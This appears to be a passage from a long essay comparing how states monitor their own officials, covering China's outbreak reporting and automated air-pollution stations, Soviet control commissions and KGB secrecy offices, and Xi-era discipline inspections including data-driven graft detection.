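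By then the warning had reached Beijing through leaked notices, a foreign health ministry and scientists from Hong Kong. In *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better*, Yang (2026) compares the hospital network to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

### Automatic air monitors

Air pollution figures used to have the same weakness as local GDP figures. City environmental bureaus took the readings and sent them to the central government, which did not check them, and city leaders' careers depended partly on the results. A bureau could leave out the dirtiest hours or write down a lower number. In 2008 the US Embassy in Beijing started publishing its own hourly readings, which were usually worse than the official ones. The public began to doubt the government's figures, and in 2012 the government began setting up an automatic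 monitoring network that eventually had more than 1,600 stations.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, used the switch to measure how much cities had been hiding. They studied 654 stations in 123 cities, looking mainly at PM10, particles no more than ten micrometers across. The stations kept the same PM10 instruments and methods. What changed was that readings now went to Beijing in real time and appeared on public websites every hour. The air itself had no reason to get dirtier on the day a city switched, so a sudden jump in the figures would point to earlier underreporting. For station *i* on day *t*, their equation is roughly

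*PM10*(*i*, *t*) = *β* × *automatic*(*i*, *t*) + trend + weather + station and month effects + error.

Here *automatic* is 0 before the switch and 1 after it, and *β* is the size of the jump. The jump was 35 micrograms per cubic meter, or 35% of the average reading after automation. The published version, Greenstone and colleagues (2022), describes the increase as immediate and lasting.

Neither satellite measurements of haze nor readings at US consulates jumped on the same dates. The jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that switched on the deadline itself. Cities that switched earlier might have picked a clean season to disguise the change. Officials had little to gain by falsifying pollutants other than PM10, which determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulfur dioxide showed no clear change.

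Of the 74 cities with good enough data to study individually, 33 showed clear underreporting. Poorer and more polluted cities were more likely to underreport.

Automation does not stop people from tampering with the air around a sensor. Greenstone and colleagues mention press reports of people spraying water in front of monitors, which lowers the reading without altering the instrument or the data. They suspect that this was less common than ordinary misreporting. The central system flags a monitor if its readings differ from those of nearby monitors, so anyone trying to avoid detection would have to spray several at once and keep doing it. Spraying also cannot explain the jump in reported PM10 after automation, since it would have lowered the new readings. The PM10 figures followed the satellite data more closely after automation, which suggests that tampering was not widespread in the early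 years.

### Measuring the known and recognizing the new

An air monitor measures something experts defined in advance. It takes a reading every hour whether or not anybody is worried, so an official who wants a lower number has to interfere with it. The hospital network, by contrast, depends on a doctor deciding there is something to report. A doctor at Central Hospital told Caixin that reporting hepatitis B took a few clicks in a pop-up window, but that "a diagnosis must be made" first. Nobody could diagnose a disease that had no name, so the rules called for expert consultation, and local officials used that requirement to hide the outbreak simply by telling doctors to wait.

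In *Wuhan*, a review of Yang's book, Cheng (2026) credits the book with showing that institutional norms, not technical shortcomings, blocked the reports. That fits the events of January, when doctors knew something was wrong and officials stopped them from reporting it. It is less convincing as a full explanation, because the Anhui hospitals had no outbreak to hide and still reported none of their 335 cases. Even with braver officials, the network might have been slow to distinguish a new virus from ordinary winter pneumonia.

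China's revised law on infectious diseases, in force since September 2025, lets the government apply its strictest controls to an outbreak before anyone knows the cause. Hospitals must now track the number of visits to fever clinics, and disease control offices also monitor online drug sales and tips from the public. In February 2026 the government announced rewards for the first people to report a major outbreak. Counting fever visits is sensible because clinics can do it without a diagnosis, so a new disease can be tracked more like air pollution.

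A sudden rise in fevers could still be influenza, and somebody has to decide whether to investigate. Yang expects China to handle the next outbreak better than the one in Wuhan, but he thinks the first uncertain days will remain the hardest, because local officials still have authority over public health and can damage their careers by reporting bad news.

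## Soviet control bodies from Rabkrin to the People's Control Committee

Soviet leaders had no automatic monitors in the provinces, so they sent inspectors to check what local officials told them. They repeatedly reorganized these inspectorates, sometimes because the inspectors had fallen under the control of the officials they were inspecting, and sometimes because they had become powerful enough to alarm somebody in Moscow.

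### Inspecting the party and the state

The Bolsheviks inherited a control agency from the tsarist government and made it a ministry in May 1918 (Belova, *Economic Crime and Punishment*). In 1920 the ministry, then run by Stalin, became the Workers' and Peasants' Inspection, known as Rabkrin. According to Anfertiev's *J. V. Stalin's Road to Power* (2018), this change gave it supervisory functions above the government.

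Rabkrin inspected ministries and factories. In the early 1920s, at Lenin's suggestion, the party created the Central Control Commission to inspect its own members for corruption, drunkenness, red tape and neglect of party tasks. Nobody could sit on both a party committee and a control commission, so in principle the inspectors could pursue anyone, even members of the Central Committee. The party merged the two inspectorates in 1923.

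*Pragmatists and Puritans* (Getty 1997) describes how the Central Control Commission lost its independence. In Moscow, Stalin's allies took it over and treated dissent as a breach of discipline. The commission met jointly with the Central Committee 13 times in the 1920s, and Stalin's faction used the inspectors' votes to enlarge its majorities. In the provinces, local party organizations "elected" the members of their control commissions, so party committees in effect chose the people who were supposed to check them.

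The captured commissions still handled many complaints and appeals. In the Western Region, whose capital was Smolensk, the control commission and Rabkrin handled more than 29,000 complaints in 1933. About 8,900 of these were for the control commission, which investigated 8,000 and expelled from the party 49% of those it investigated. It officially reported settling 55% of complaints to the complainant's satisfaction. It also heard appeals and found that 75% of that year's expulsions from collective farms had been wrong.

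An inspectorate can handle many complaints and still be controlled by the officials it is supposed to inspect. Local party secretaries steered purges away from their friends and toward their opponents, and the complaint figures do not show whose cases the commission did not pursue.

### The split of 1934

At the 1934 party congress, Stalin complained about provincial chiefs who thought Moscow's decisions "were not written for them, but for fools". He blamed nine-tenths of the country's failures on the lack of a proper system for checking whether officials carried out decisions. The congress replaced the joint inspectorate with a Soviet Control Commission for the state and a Party Control Commission for the party.

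The main change was in the provinces. Moscow now appointed the Party Control Commission's regional representatives, called plenipotentiaries, who answered only to Moscow. They could attend any party meeting in the country and give binding orders to district party committees. But they still needed offices and supplies, and within months one complained that the regional leadership was using these to make him dependent on it.

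The plenipotentiaries also found that the economy depended on the practices they were supposed to stop. One of them, Frenkel of Stalingrad, told his colleagues about two farm managers who had received construction plans but no materials. Suppliers offered them nails and glass in return for meat, bread and money, and the managers decided to break the law because they could not build otherwise. In Ukraine, a state farm director sold 450 of the farm's pigs without permission. When someone asked how the district party committee viewed this, the inspector replied that the committee, the district council and the prosecutor had all received pigs, "and everybody was happy".

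### Rumiantsev and Paparde

Ivan Rumiantsev, a party member since 1905 who sat on its Central Committee, had run the Western Region's party organization since 1929. Factories and a district were named after him, and his birthday was celebrated for two days. Moscow judged him by results such as the flax harvest, so he hired talented people whatever their political background. Leonid Paparde, who arrived as plenipotentiary in 1935, was the son of a Latvian peasant and saw class enemies everywhere. Moscow judged him partly by how many investigations and expulsions he produced, so neither man could do his job well without making the other's harder.

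Paparde got his first chance that summer, when the party was checking its members' documents. The Central Committee criticized Smolensk for leaving the work to clerks, who had expelled innocent people in batches. Getty thinks the Party Control Commission probably supplied the evidence. Two days after the criticism, Paparde attacked the city's party leaders in a speech, which the party-controlled local newspaper took two weeks to print. Rumiantsev publicly admitted to "gross political mistakes", and district secretaries began to blame one another and their superiors.

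The regional leaders struck back in March 1936, when new rules required plenipotentiaries to tell regional party chiefs regularly what they planned to investigate. The commission's disciplinary panels no longer had to examine complaints against party leaders. They only had to make sure that the responsible party organization received them, so anyone who complained about a local boss risked having the boss read the letter.

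In early 1937 Paparde and Rumiantsev fought openly. Paparde had gathered evidence against Reznikov, an official on Rumiantsev's staff, and persuaded the local prosecutor to approve an arrest. Rumiantsev called the secret police in Moscow, who said they had nothing on Reznikov, and he refused to allow the arrest. Paparde expelled Reznikov from the party anyway. Rumiantsev asked one of his district secretaries, "Who is your boss, Paparde or the obkom [regional party committee]?" Another secretary, Kosykh, survived a public attack by Paparde and soon rose to a regional post. When the party held elections by secret ballot in May, members voted out none of its more than 70 regional chiefs.

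Stalin then turned to the police. In June 1937 Lazar Kaganovich, the Party Control Commission's first chairman, came to Smolensk and supervised the arrest of Rumiantsev and nearly all the region's leaders. Paparde became acting second secretary. In January 1938 the police arrested him too because of his ties to a former boss in Siberia. The state executed him that August after a fifteen-minute trial.

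In 1939 the party let its regional committees discipline their own members again, and the inspectors apparently lost the power to give direct orders. Getty points out that Stalin could have killed the regional bosses much earlier if that had been his plan. Instead he spent years trying to restrain them by other means, which suggests that he wanted inspection to work but could not make it work.

Evidence from one region is limited, but Smolensk was close to the national median in population and party size, and inspectors in Saratov, on the Volga, faced a similar conflict. Local officials found it harder to co-opt an inspector sent from Moscow than one they had chosen, but the inspector still had to persuade Moscow to side with him against an official who delivered the harvest.

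### What inspectors found in the factories

The Party Control Commission's files for 1934–39 cover more than 3,000 investigations of economic officials. Belova groups the typical offenses as falsification, poor quality, illegal exchange of goods, overcharging, embezzlement and bribery. Courts were poorly suited to many of these cases because they relied on complaints. When a glassworks traded window glass for dairy products and fish for its workers' canteen, both sides were pleased. An inspector with access to the plant could still discover the trade, and in this case the director was expelled from the party and tried.

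To show why even an honest manager broke the rules, Belova describes an imaginary one who does so more than five times without stealing anything. The plant's supplies do not arrive, and the ministry tells the manager to make do. The manager sends an agent to coax the suppliers, which is illegal, and has to disguise the agent's pay in the factory's budget. The supplier wants goods in return, which is also illegal. To raise the money, the manager overcharges customers and sells some output to buyers outside the plan.

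Inspectors could therefore find offenders almost everywhere, but they enforced the rules selectively. The Yaroslavl tire works had also bartered its products, trading them for confectionery, and had supplied the city party committee and the secret police outside the plan. Its managers escaped severe punishment because the plant had met its targets. Enforcement also came in bursts. After a December 1934 decree banned pay increases, inspectors issued reprimands in January but had turned to other matters by spring.

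### Punishing the manager or correcting the order

When an order fails, the leader does not know whether the manager was slacking or the order was impossible to carry out. The economic historian Andrei Markevich modeled this problem in *The Dictator's Dilemma: to Punish or to Assist?*, which extends Wintrobe's idea from the loyalty of subjects to the performance of managers.

In the model, planners issue an impossible order with probability *a*. The manager can tell that it is impossible, but the leader cannot. Managers make no effort on impossible orders, and on feasible ones they slack with probability *s*. When an order fails, the chance that the manager is to blame is therefore

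(1 − *a*)*s* / ((1 − *a*)*s* + *a*).

If one order in five is impossible and managers slack on a quarter of the rest, half of all failures are the planners' fault. Punishing the manager would get the job done only in the other half, while sending extra supplies every time would reward slacking. Markevich concludes that a leader should both punish and help when the project is important enough to justify doing both. For less important projects, the leader should sometimes punish without helping and sometimes help while threatening punishment.

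The Party Control Commission could do all of these things. It could expel managers or send them to court, but it could also press their suppliers or ask for resources on their behalf. In March 1934, for example, it proposed moving 200 tons of sulphur to a chemical plant that needed it. Markevich coded about 500 decisions on economic cases that its governing bureau took in six selected years. The table gives the three most common responses as shares of each year's decisions:

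| Year | Punishment and help | Threat and help | Punishment alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 34% | 21% | 33% |
| 1937 | 39% | 24% | 27% |
| 1940 | 5% | 71% | 5% |
| 1944 | 4% | 45% | 5% |
| 1948 | 0% | 3% | 89% |
| 1951 | 20% | 7% | 61% |

Markevich argues that after the Great Terror of 1937–38 a threat was usually enough, because managers had seen what could happen to them. Stalin could not do without his managers during the war, so threats gradually lost their force, and after it inspectors had to start punishing people again.

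The mix of cases may explain more of the jump in 1948. Theft and fraud, which extra supplies would not resolve, made up 24 of the 37 economic cases that year, but only two of 127 in 1940. The comparison between defense and civilian industry is better evidence for the model. The bureau combined punishment with help in 23.5% of defense cases, where Stalin's priorities were highest, and in 18.6% of the others. The gap is in the direction the model predicts, but it is small.

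In 1940, inspectors offered some kind of help in 78% of their decisions. This often meant accepting that a plant lacked something it needed to carry out its orders, rather than automatically blaming the manager.

### How many inspectors Stalin wanted

Markevich (2011), in *How Much Control is Enough?*, finds that Stalin deliberately limited the size of the control system on several occasions and encouraged whistle-blowing, partly to save money. The Party Control Commission had a central staff of 97 in 1934 and only 15 to 20 during the war. Its bureau still could not keep up with the reports it received from plenipotentiaries. Between July 1940 and February 1941 it received 789 and took decisions on 83.

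Stalin also had to worry about the inspectors' loyalty. He had separate party inspectors because he feared that local party committees, which worked with factories every day, would side with the factories. The number of inspectorates grew because he could not fully trust any one of them.

An inspector who can give orders may contradict a minister or a party secretary. In the working-paper version of *How Much Control is Enough?*, Markevich calls this the risk of a "chaos of orders". Saratov's party chief made the same self-serving but valid complaint in 1935, when he said that the inspectors were becoming "a second center" of power. Taking away their authority would have created a different problem, because Stalin's orders never covered every circumstance and somebody on the spot had to decide what to do. Stalin gave the plenipotentiaries wide powers in 1934 and had cut them back by 1939.

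Stalin was cautious with the state's inspectors. In 1940 the government replaced the Soviet Control Commission with a stronger body to watch over state money and materials. This body became the Ministry of State Control in 1946 and asked that year for the right to conduct criminal investigations and send cases directly to the courts, but Stalin refused.

### Millions of volunteers

In 1962 Khrushchev reunited party and state inspection, as Lenin's party had done in 1923, and recruited millions of volunteers to help. The new Party-State Control Committee could punish and dismiss officials in every branch of the economy and the administration. Its chairman, Alexander Shelepin, was also a secretary of the Central Committee and a deputy prime minister. Adams, in *Institutional Change in the 1970s*, argues that a shrewd chairman could have used this position to challenge the party's Secretariat.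 In December 1965, a year after Khrushchev's fall, Shelepin's rivals replaced the committee with the People's Control Committee, which was not a party agency and had a much less prominent chairman.

The volunteers stayed, and their number grew from about 5 million in 1965 to 9.5 million by January 1976. Most worked in groups inside factories, farms and offices, so they were often inspecting their own bosses. More than 90% of the groups' chairmen were also leaders in the local party organization. Adams treats this overlap as a sign that the party did not fully trust volunteers who were not members, but it also made it easy for the people being inspected to control the groups.

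The volunteers could inspect almost any aspect of production, and the committees above them could impose penalties. In 1971 inspectors found that the Proletariat Plant in Leningrad had claimed productivity growth of 19.2% when the real figure was 8.9%. The city's committee fined the plant 78,000 rubles and demanded a new plan. Other inspections covered the quality of synthetic fibers, the storage of fertilizer and the construction of barns. The national committee's complaints bureau received 430,000 letters and 580,000 visitors in about eighteen months.

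Adams thought that the committee's influence was growing, because it advised on draft laws and proposed changes to the economic plan. Much of the evidence came from the inspectors themselves. Adams interviewed more than 60 control officials and workers in December 1975 with the committee's cooperation, and one of the committee's own officials said that its work on planning saved hundreds of millions of rubles a year. But in 1975 the party leadership criticized inspectors for recording shortcomings mechanically and doing nothing to correct them. Uzbekistan continued to report nonexistent cotton in the following years, although millions of volunteers were helping with inspections.

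Mikhail Gorbachev's government later cut back inspections because they disrupted work, although in 1987 it also put state quality inspectors into civilian factories.

### Questions outside the inspectors' remit

Soviet inspectors were good at finding missing money, false invoices, goods sent to the wrong customer and unmet plant targets. In each case they could compare what had happened with what Moscow had ordered, but they had much less scope to question the orders themselves. In 1936 Nikolai Ezhov, then head of the Party Control Commission, told its plenipotentiaries not to "spend your time thinking up new questions to put before the Central Committee". Their job was to verify that officials carried out decisions.

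The party sometimes defined the job more broadly. In 1939 Georgy Malenkov, citing Stalin, said that checks had to cover whether directives were correct as well as whether officials had followed them. The help that inspectors arranged in 1940 suggests that they checked both in small matters. But an inspector could report that a factory construction site had no cement without asking whether the country needed the factory or whether its design was safe.

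Neither Belova's list of offenses nor the eight kinds of violation in Markevich's data includes dangerous design. Some safety problems may have been recorded as "poor quality", but an inspector who compares a product with the official standard will not notice that the standard is wrong. By the 1970s, People's Control did inspect water pollution, after the party and government ordered it to.

The inspectors also lacked authority over the most senior officials. When a case involved Sergo Ordzhonikidze, Stalin's chief of heavy industry, the Party Control Commission asked him to deal with it and did not threaten him. It referred cases against people of his rank to Stalin and the Central Committee. An inspector who found a fault in a project Stalin had ordered would have had to report it to Stalin.

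## China's discipline inspectors and central inspection tours

Xi Jinping has kept enlarging his inspectorates since he became China's party leader in 2012, whereas Stalin kept his small and took back much of the power he gave them. Xi's inspectors punished 983,000 people in 2025. They now check higher education policy and rural water projects as well as officials' finances.

### One staff with two names

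The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI) enforces the party's rules on its own members. Its secretary, Li Xi, also belongs to the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership group, so he outranks the ministers and provincial party secretaries his staff investigate. In August 2026, 116 of the commission's members attended its session, according to China Daily's *CPC top discipline commission meets in Beijing* (2026).

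Until 2018 the CCDI worked jointly with the Ministry of Supervision, a government department. That year China abolished the ministry and created the National Supervisory Commission, a state body outside the government. The new commission and the CCDI are formally separate but share one staff. Cowhig's *County-Level Inspections* (2026) traces this arrangement through the party's regulations.

The political scientist Christopher Carothers explains in *Xi's Anti-Corruption Campaign* that the merger also took in the prosecutors' anti-corruption department and about a fifth of the staff of prosecutors' offices nationwide. The CCDI could discipline only party members, but the new commission can pursue any state employee who exercises public power. For example, it can punish a village committee member who never joined the party, even if the offense falls short of a crime. Courts can now use the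 investigators' findings directly as evidence.

The 2018 law gave investigators a form of detention called *liuzhi*, which replaced the party's practice of locking up its own members without any basis in state law. Investigators can hold a suspect without a lawyer for three months, extendable to six, and an amendment in force since June 2025 allows longer detention in some serious cases. They detained 47,000 people in 2025, according to gmt8press' *In 2025, the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection* (2026), which summarizes the CCDI's annual report. That is about one detention for every 22 cases opened. People in isolation may reveal what they would otherwise hide, but they may also say whatever will end the interrogation, as the disputed confessions in the Uzbek cotton affair suggest.

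The CCDI also keeps permanent teams inside other institutions. By January 2016 it had one in each of the 139 central party and state bodies. After a trial in Laos in 2017, it also posted inspectors to overseas construction projects, most of them run by state companies. Resident inspectors have time to learn how a ministry works, but working every day beside the people they watch can easily make them dependent on those people, as Stalin's representatives in the provinces found.

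### A tour from selection to return visit

Central inspection teams are harder to capture because they leave after a few months. They carried out 297 inspections in Xi's first five-year term, 3.6 times as many as in the previous five years. For the first time, they covered every province, every central state agency and all the main state companies and centrally managed universities.

Each round typically has dozens of targets, which the party does not announce in advance. The party planned two rounds for 2026, according to Tracking People's Daily's *What the CCDI Plenary Tells us about China's Anti-Corruption & Discipline Inspection*. At the launch of the second round in October, a leading group headed by Li Xi named 32 targets, including the Ministry of Education, Peking University and Tsinghua University. Li told the teams to focus on how well these institutions were implementing the Central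 Committee's decisions on higher education, according to China Daily's *China's anti-graft chief urges concrete measures to promote high-quality disciplinary inspection* (2026).

An inspection team usually includes staff from the CCDI, the party's Organization Department and the National Audit Office, who between them can look into misconduct, appointments and accounts. None of these bodies specializes in engineering, so a team that received a complaint about a reactor's design would need outside help to judge it.

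On arrival, the team meets the institution's leaders and publishes a telephone number and a postal address for complaints about them. It then stays for about two months, interviewing leaders and staff one at a time and reading files. Liu Shaoqi spent about as long in Hunan in 1961. People can use the hotline to complain without going through local officials. The propaganda department in J. Prefecture, which withheld some complaints from the province, could not have blocked a call to a team from Beijing.

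The team reports its findings to the leading group in Beijing and hands over evidence against individuals for separate investigation. Inspections have reportedly supplied leads for more than half of the cases against leading officials under Xi. The team also gives the institution's party committee a list of problems to correct. The committee publishes a report describing 10 to 100 corrective measures, usually 6 to 12 months after the inspection ends.

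One such report came from the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which oversees state companies. Inspectors visited it from March to June 2019 and complained, among other things, of "a mountain of documents and a sea of meetings". In March 2020 the agency replied that it had cut outgoing paperwork by 45.4% and merged 50 information systems into one data center. Most of the exchange concerned the inspectors' complaint that the agency was mishandling Xi's reform of state companies.

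The criticized institution writes these reports itself, so they need checking. The China State Shipbuilding Corporation drew up 213 corrections after an inspection in early 2019 and claimed to have completed 212 by the end of the year. Carothers thinks such accounts are probably exaggerated and that some institutions hardly carry out what they announce. To address this, the party makes return visits, in which later teams ask about unfinished work from the previous inspection. This gives the party another chance to catch false claims.

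### From corruption to everything else

After a round of inspections in 2018, 30 institutions, mostly provincial governments, reported 459 measures. Carothers classified just under 30% of them as dealing directly with corruption. The most common kind concerned how the institution was organized and managed, and others concerned loyalty or the implementation of party policy.

In a March 2021 talk, Carothers reported that words related to corruption had become less common in inspection reports since 2012, while mentions of Xi had increased, according to a summary by the University of Pennsylvania's China center, CSCC. He and Zhang later extended this work to hundreds of reports. In *From Corruption Control to Everything Control* (2023), they argue that inspections began as a way to curb corruption and became a general tool of government.

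Fujian province's 2018 report, which described 31 measures, shows how much one inspection can cover. The province had found local financial statistics being manipulated and held 19 people accountable, and had disciplined 183 people for protecting criminals. It had also organized more than 10,000 small groups to teach officials political slogans in "folksy language" and commissioned television programs to inspire "deep gratitude" to Xi.

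A ruler facing Wintrobe's dilemma would want to find the false statistics. Carothers suggested in his talk that Xi's inspections are an attempt to get accurate information without political liberalization. Inspectors have also criticized Jiangsu for its debts, Ningxia for poor pollution control and Shandong for overcrowded schools. Ordinary people suffer from these problems, and local leaders would rather keep them quiet.

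Faulting officials for insufficient loyalty makes it harder to trust what they tell the next inspection team. An official whose province has just been criticized this way has a good reason to praise central policy in an interview, regardless of its local effects.

### Local commissions

Provinces, cities and counties have their own discipline commissions, each of which answers to both the local party committee and the commission one level up. This makes the local party secretary, the most important person for the commission to watch, one of its bosses. Reforms that began in 2013 gave the higher commission more say in choosing the local chief inspector and required local inspectors to report leads to it, but inspectors still live and work among the officials they investigate.

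Like the Soviet control commissions of the 1920s, China's discipline inspectors can be busy and useful as long as they don't investigate people with power or connections. A county secretary would probably welcome an inspector who finds a broken water pipe, unless one of the secretary's relatives was responsible for it. County inspectors are certainly busy. Cowhig translated ten short articles about them from November 2026, including accounts of work on drinking water for farmers and herders, obstacles to improving farmland, and the tourist trade.

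### The numbers for 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the inspectors opened a record 1.012 million cases, according to Chinascope's *China Reports Record 1 Million Corruption Cases in 2025*. Cao (2026), in *China's anti-graft efforts deepen in 2025, with 115 senior officials probed*, reports that they punished 983,000 people, up from 889,000 in 2024, and investigated 115 officials at or above provincial or ministerial rank, 42 more than the year before. From January to September 2026 they punished 680,000 people, including 105 officials at or above that rank, according to Dong and Sun (2026) in *前三季度全国纪检监察机关处分68万人 包括105名省部级及以上干部*.

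| | 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases opened | 1,012,000 | 800,000 |
| People punished | 983,000 | 680,000 |
| Senior officials investigated | 115 | 73 |
| Senior officials punished | 69 | 105 |

More senior officials were punished in 2026 than were put under investigation, because many of the punished officials' cases began in 2025. In April, Caixin's *China's Graft Crackdown Targets Senior Officials* (2026) reported that 30 senior officials had been investigated in three months, up from 13 in the same period of 2025. The pace then slowed, and over nine months it was slightly below the 2025 average.

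Most of the people punished are not powerful. Of the 680,000 punished in 2026, 467,000 were in villages, companies and other places outside the ranks of officials. In the same nine months the inspectors dealt with people 1.385 million times. Half of these ended in criticism or a similar light measure, and only 4.1% fell into the most serious category, which covers suspected crimes.

The CCDI publicly announces only some of its cases against senior officials. In its annual report, it reported opening cases in 2025 against 181 officials whom the party center manages directly, according to *China's anti-graft authorities reveal extent of year's work* (Yang Zekun, 2026). Announcements on its website that year covered only 65, according to China Daily (2026). One of the officials named was Jiang Chaoliang, who ran Hubei's party organization when the coronavirus appeared in Wuhan and was investigated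 for corruption more than five years later.

The inspectors also investigate one another. In 2025 they opened cases against 4,119 of their own staff and punished 3,763 (Yang Zekun, 2026, *China's disciplinary bodies penalize over 3,700 staff in 2025*). These figures don't measure how many corrupt inspectors remain, just as a count of a million cases doesn't measure how much corruption there is. As with the Soviet fraud cases, a rise may only mean that investigators are looking harder.

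### Less graft or less work

Carothers therefore looks for effects outside the case files. After the campaign began, sales of luxury goods fell, companies spent less on entertainment and travel, and expensive restaurants lost business. Officials received smaller discounts when they bought apartments. Local governments sold less land after inspections.

The apartment discounts are the most convincing of these. An official who pays closer to the market price is probably getting fewer favors, whereas one who stops going to expensive restaurants may just be taking the money more discreetly. The drop in land sales is harder to interpret. Corrupt deals may have disappeared, but honest officials may also have stopped approving sales because any land deal looks suspicious.

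Chinese officials call the second problem "not working". Some officials work slowly or avoid taking the initiative, especially when dealing with businesses, because they fear the investigators. Suppose each decision involving money has a 1% chance of leading to an investigation. An official who makes ten such decisions a year then has about a 10% chance of being investigated, and one who makes a hundred has about a 63% chance. Being innocent helps, but officials can lower the risk more dependably by making fewer decisions.

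Evidence of this passivity comes mainly from complaints in official media and by commentators, so it doesn't show how common passivity is or how much the campaign adds to ordinary laziness. Official statements deny that fighting corruption conflicts with economic growth. Still, Carothers found some passivity in every major anti-corruption campaign in the party's history, and inspection teams often list it among an institution's failings. One of the articles Cowhig translated in November 2026 is about encouraging officials to act while staying within the rules, so the party evidently still considers passivity a problem.

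Passivity could keep a concern from being put in writing, since a frightened official may worry about being asked later why they approved the project. It could also delay the response, since a superior who receives the warning may wait for instructions instead of closing the plant. But the campaign also puts some pressure on officials to act, because inspectors punish neglect. In September 2020, inspectors reported disciplining 1,112 officials in Beijing for failing in their duties against COVID-19 earlier that year.

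### Software that looks for graft

Inspectors used to depend on complaints and spot checks, but some local commissions now use AI and other data analysis to find cases nobody has reported. The law scholar Lü Jingsheng collected examples in an October 2026 opinion piece, which Cowhig's *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption* (2026) translates. In Yuechi, a county in Sichuan, a monitoring platform flagged a nursing home whose spending per resident was 20% above the county average. The home's deputy director had been inventing care subsidies. In Xuyong, also in Sichuan, a search of almost ten years of data found 35 suspicious winning bids for rural projects, and investigators opened cases against seven people.

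Lü wants the government to do more of this, so he chose successful examples. His figures for Jingmen, a city in Hubei, are more informative because they include false alarms. Inspectors there built 43 analytical models, which flagged more than 3,900 suspicious entries and produced 85 leads. Only about 2% of the flags became leads, but the models may still be worthwhile if each flag is quick to check.

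Software of this kind compares records with one another, so it can detect a nursing home that spends more than its neighbors but not a design fault shared by every nursing home in the province. Cowhig adds that the results depend on who controls the data and decides what counts as abnormal. A county secretary with influence over the local commission might be able to keep some accounts out of the search.

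### The resolution of October 2026

On October 29, 2026, the Central Committee adopted a long resolution on party discipline, which Xinhua released on November 1 as *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2026). Xi led the drafting group. The group received 1,173 suggested changes and accepted 208, according to Xinhua's *CPC charts course for tougher action against corruption, stronger self-governance* (2026). The resolution's more than 200 measures cover newer kinds of graft, such as payments in virtual currency, business conducted through proxies, and jobs that companies give officials after retirement.

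The party presents discipline as a substitute for rotation in power. The meeting's official summary, Beijing Review's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), says the party has found two ways to escape the historical cycle in which regimes rise and fall: the people's oversight of the government and the party's reform of itself.

The resolution's Chinese text requires officials to speak honestly and expose mistakes, but also to align their thinking with the Central Committee's assessment of the situation and avoid improper criticism of the center. An engineer who thinks the center has misjudged a danger would find it hard to obey all these rules. The text also forbids anonymous false accusations and making up rumors. Banning malicious lies is reasonable, but in January 2020 police in Wuhan treated doctors' accurate warnings as rumors.

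Another passage calls for judging officials by their "party spirit", which includes loyalty as well as honesty. To do this, the departments that handle promotions are to share information with discipline inspectors, inspection teams, auditors and the offices that receive petitions. Combining these records could expose corruption that no single record reveals. It could also let the people who decide an official's next job see what that official told an inspector.

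One provision seems to conflict with this by barring party organizations from making subordinates uphold the "personal authority" of whoever is in charge. Reuters' *China Communist Party tightens discipline and loyalty* (2026) interprets it as aimed at local bosses, and the document containing the provision also requires members to defend Xi's position as the party's "core".

### A danger the leader favors

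Critics say Xi uses the inspectors to remove rivals and enforce loyalty. Carothers accepts that the campaign has spared Xi's family and close allies, but argues that it has made corruption riskier at every level. Both views can be true, since a leader who wants obedience also wants to know who is stealing from him. They lead to different predictions only when a warning is about one of the leader's own decisions.

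Suppose Xi has personally backed a new type of reactor, and an engineer at the state company building it thinks it is unsafe. If the inspectors are an effective check, the engineer can call the hotline when a team arrives, and the company's director cannot stop the call. The team tells Beijing, experts examine the design, and a later team checks that the company has fixed it. If the inspectors mainly enforce loyalty, the team will see a project behind schedule and an employee who questions a central decision, and the engineer, expecting this, will probably not call.

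Whether inspectors would want to know about a problem with the reactor depends on the problem. Inspectors of either kind would want to know if the company had bought cheap steel and kept the difference. They have found plenty of wrongdoing in programs that Xi cares about. In the first eleven months of 2019, they disciplined more than 99,000 people for corruption in the campaign against poverty, one of his best-known policies. But those people were damaging the policy, so punishing them helped Xi carry it out.

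The loyalty reading is more persuasive if the fault is in the design Xi approved. Inspectors measure institutions against central decisions, and the published corrections Carothers describes aim to carry out those decisions better. None of his examples shows an inspector advising Beijing to drop one. That is weak evidence, because a team would put such advice in its confidential report, not a public document. A researcher could get a little further by sorting the published measures by whether they speed up, slow down or change a project Xi has backed. Even a few that slowed one down for safety reasons would count against the loyalty reading.

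A leader who wanted to hear objections to his own projects could order the teams to collect them. Li Xi's published instructions for the universities in October 2026 were about implementing the Central Committee's decisions.

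## State security officers and First Departments in Soviet institutes and plants

The KGB assigned officers to Soviet factories and research institutes year-round, whereas China's central inspection teams leave after about two months. Most workplaces also had their own secrecy office, known from 1965 as the First Department. Together, the officers and these offices kept knowledge from spreading and gave leaders information about the workplace that did not depend on the ministry in charge. For example, the KGB reported cracked concrete and bad welding at Chernobyl before the nuclear accident of April 1986.

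### A working day in the First Department

Lezina (2020), in *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy*, reconstructs the secrecy system from KGB regulations. A First Department registered, copied and stored secret papers, and employees could get them only from its staff. Even bakeries and sewing factories had one, because so many documents were secret and the rules forbade mixing them with ordinary ones.

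An engineer who wanted a senior post usually needed a clearance. The personnel office sent the First Department the applicant's autobiography, a questionnaire and a list of close relatives. The First Department made an initial check and passed the file to the KGB, which searched its own records and those of the ordinary police. The KGB could refuse an applicant just for having relatives in a capitalist country. The rules forbade telling applicants that the KGB had turned them down, so managers had to invent another reason.

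Cleared employees had to follow detailed rules. At one Soviet state committee for science, they had to seal their safes, report lost papers immediately and account for every secret document before going on leave, according to the CIA's *Procedure for Handling Classified Materials in the USSR State Scientific-Technical Committee*. They also had to report colleagues whose behavior might give a secret away.

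Soviet researchers needed permission to publish, but humanities institutes won the right to decide for themselves which works needed a secrecy review, according to the historian Bukharin. The practice continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Moscow Times (2015) reported that scientists at a Moscow State University biology institute were told at a meeting in October 2015 that they should ask the First Department before publishing. Ten years later the university counted seminar talks, peer reviews and articles rejected by journals as publications, according to T-invariant's *Don't leave room 663* (2025).

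The KGB also vetted anyone who wanted to travel abroad and sent its opinion to the party's travel commissions or the police. In Ukraine in 1986, these checks stopped 421 people from traveling. Only 103 of them knew secrets, and the rest had something compromising in their files.

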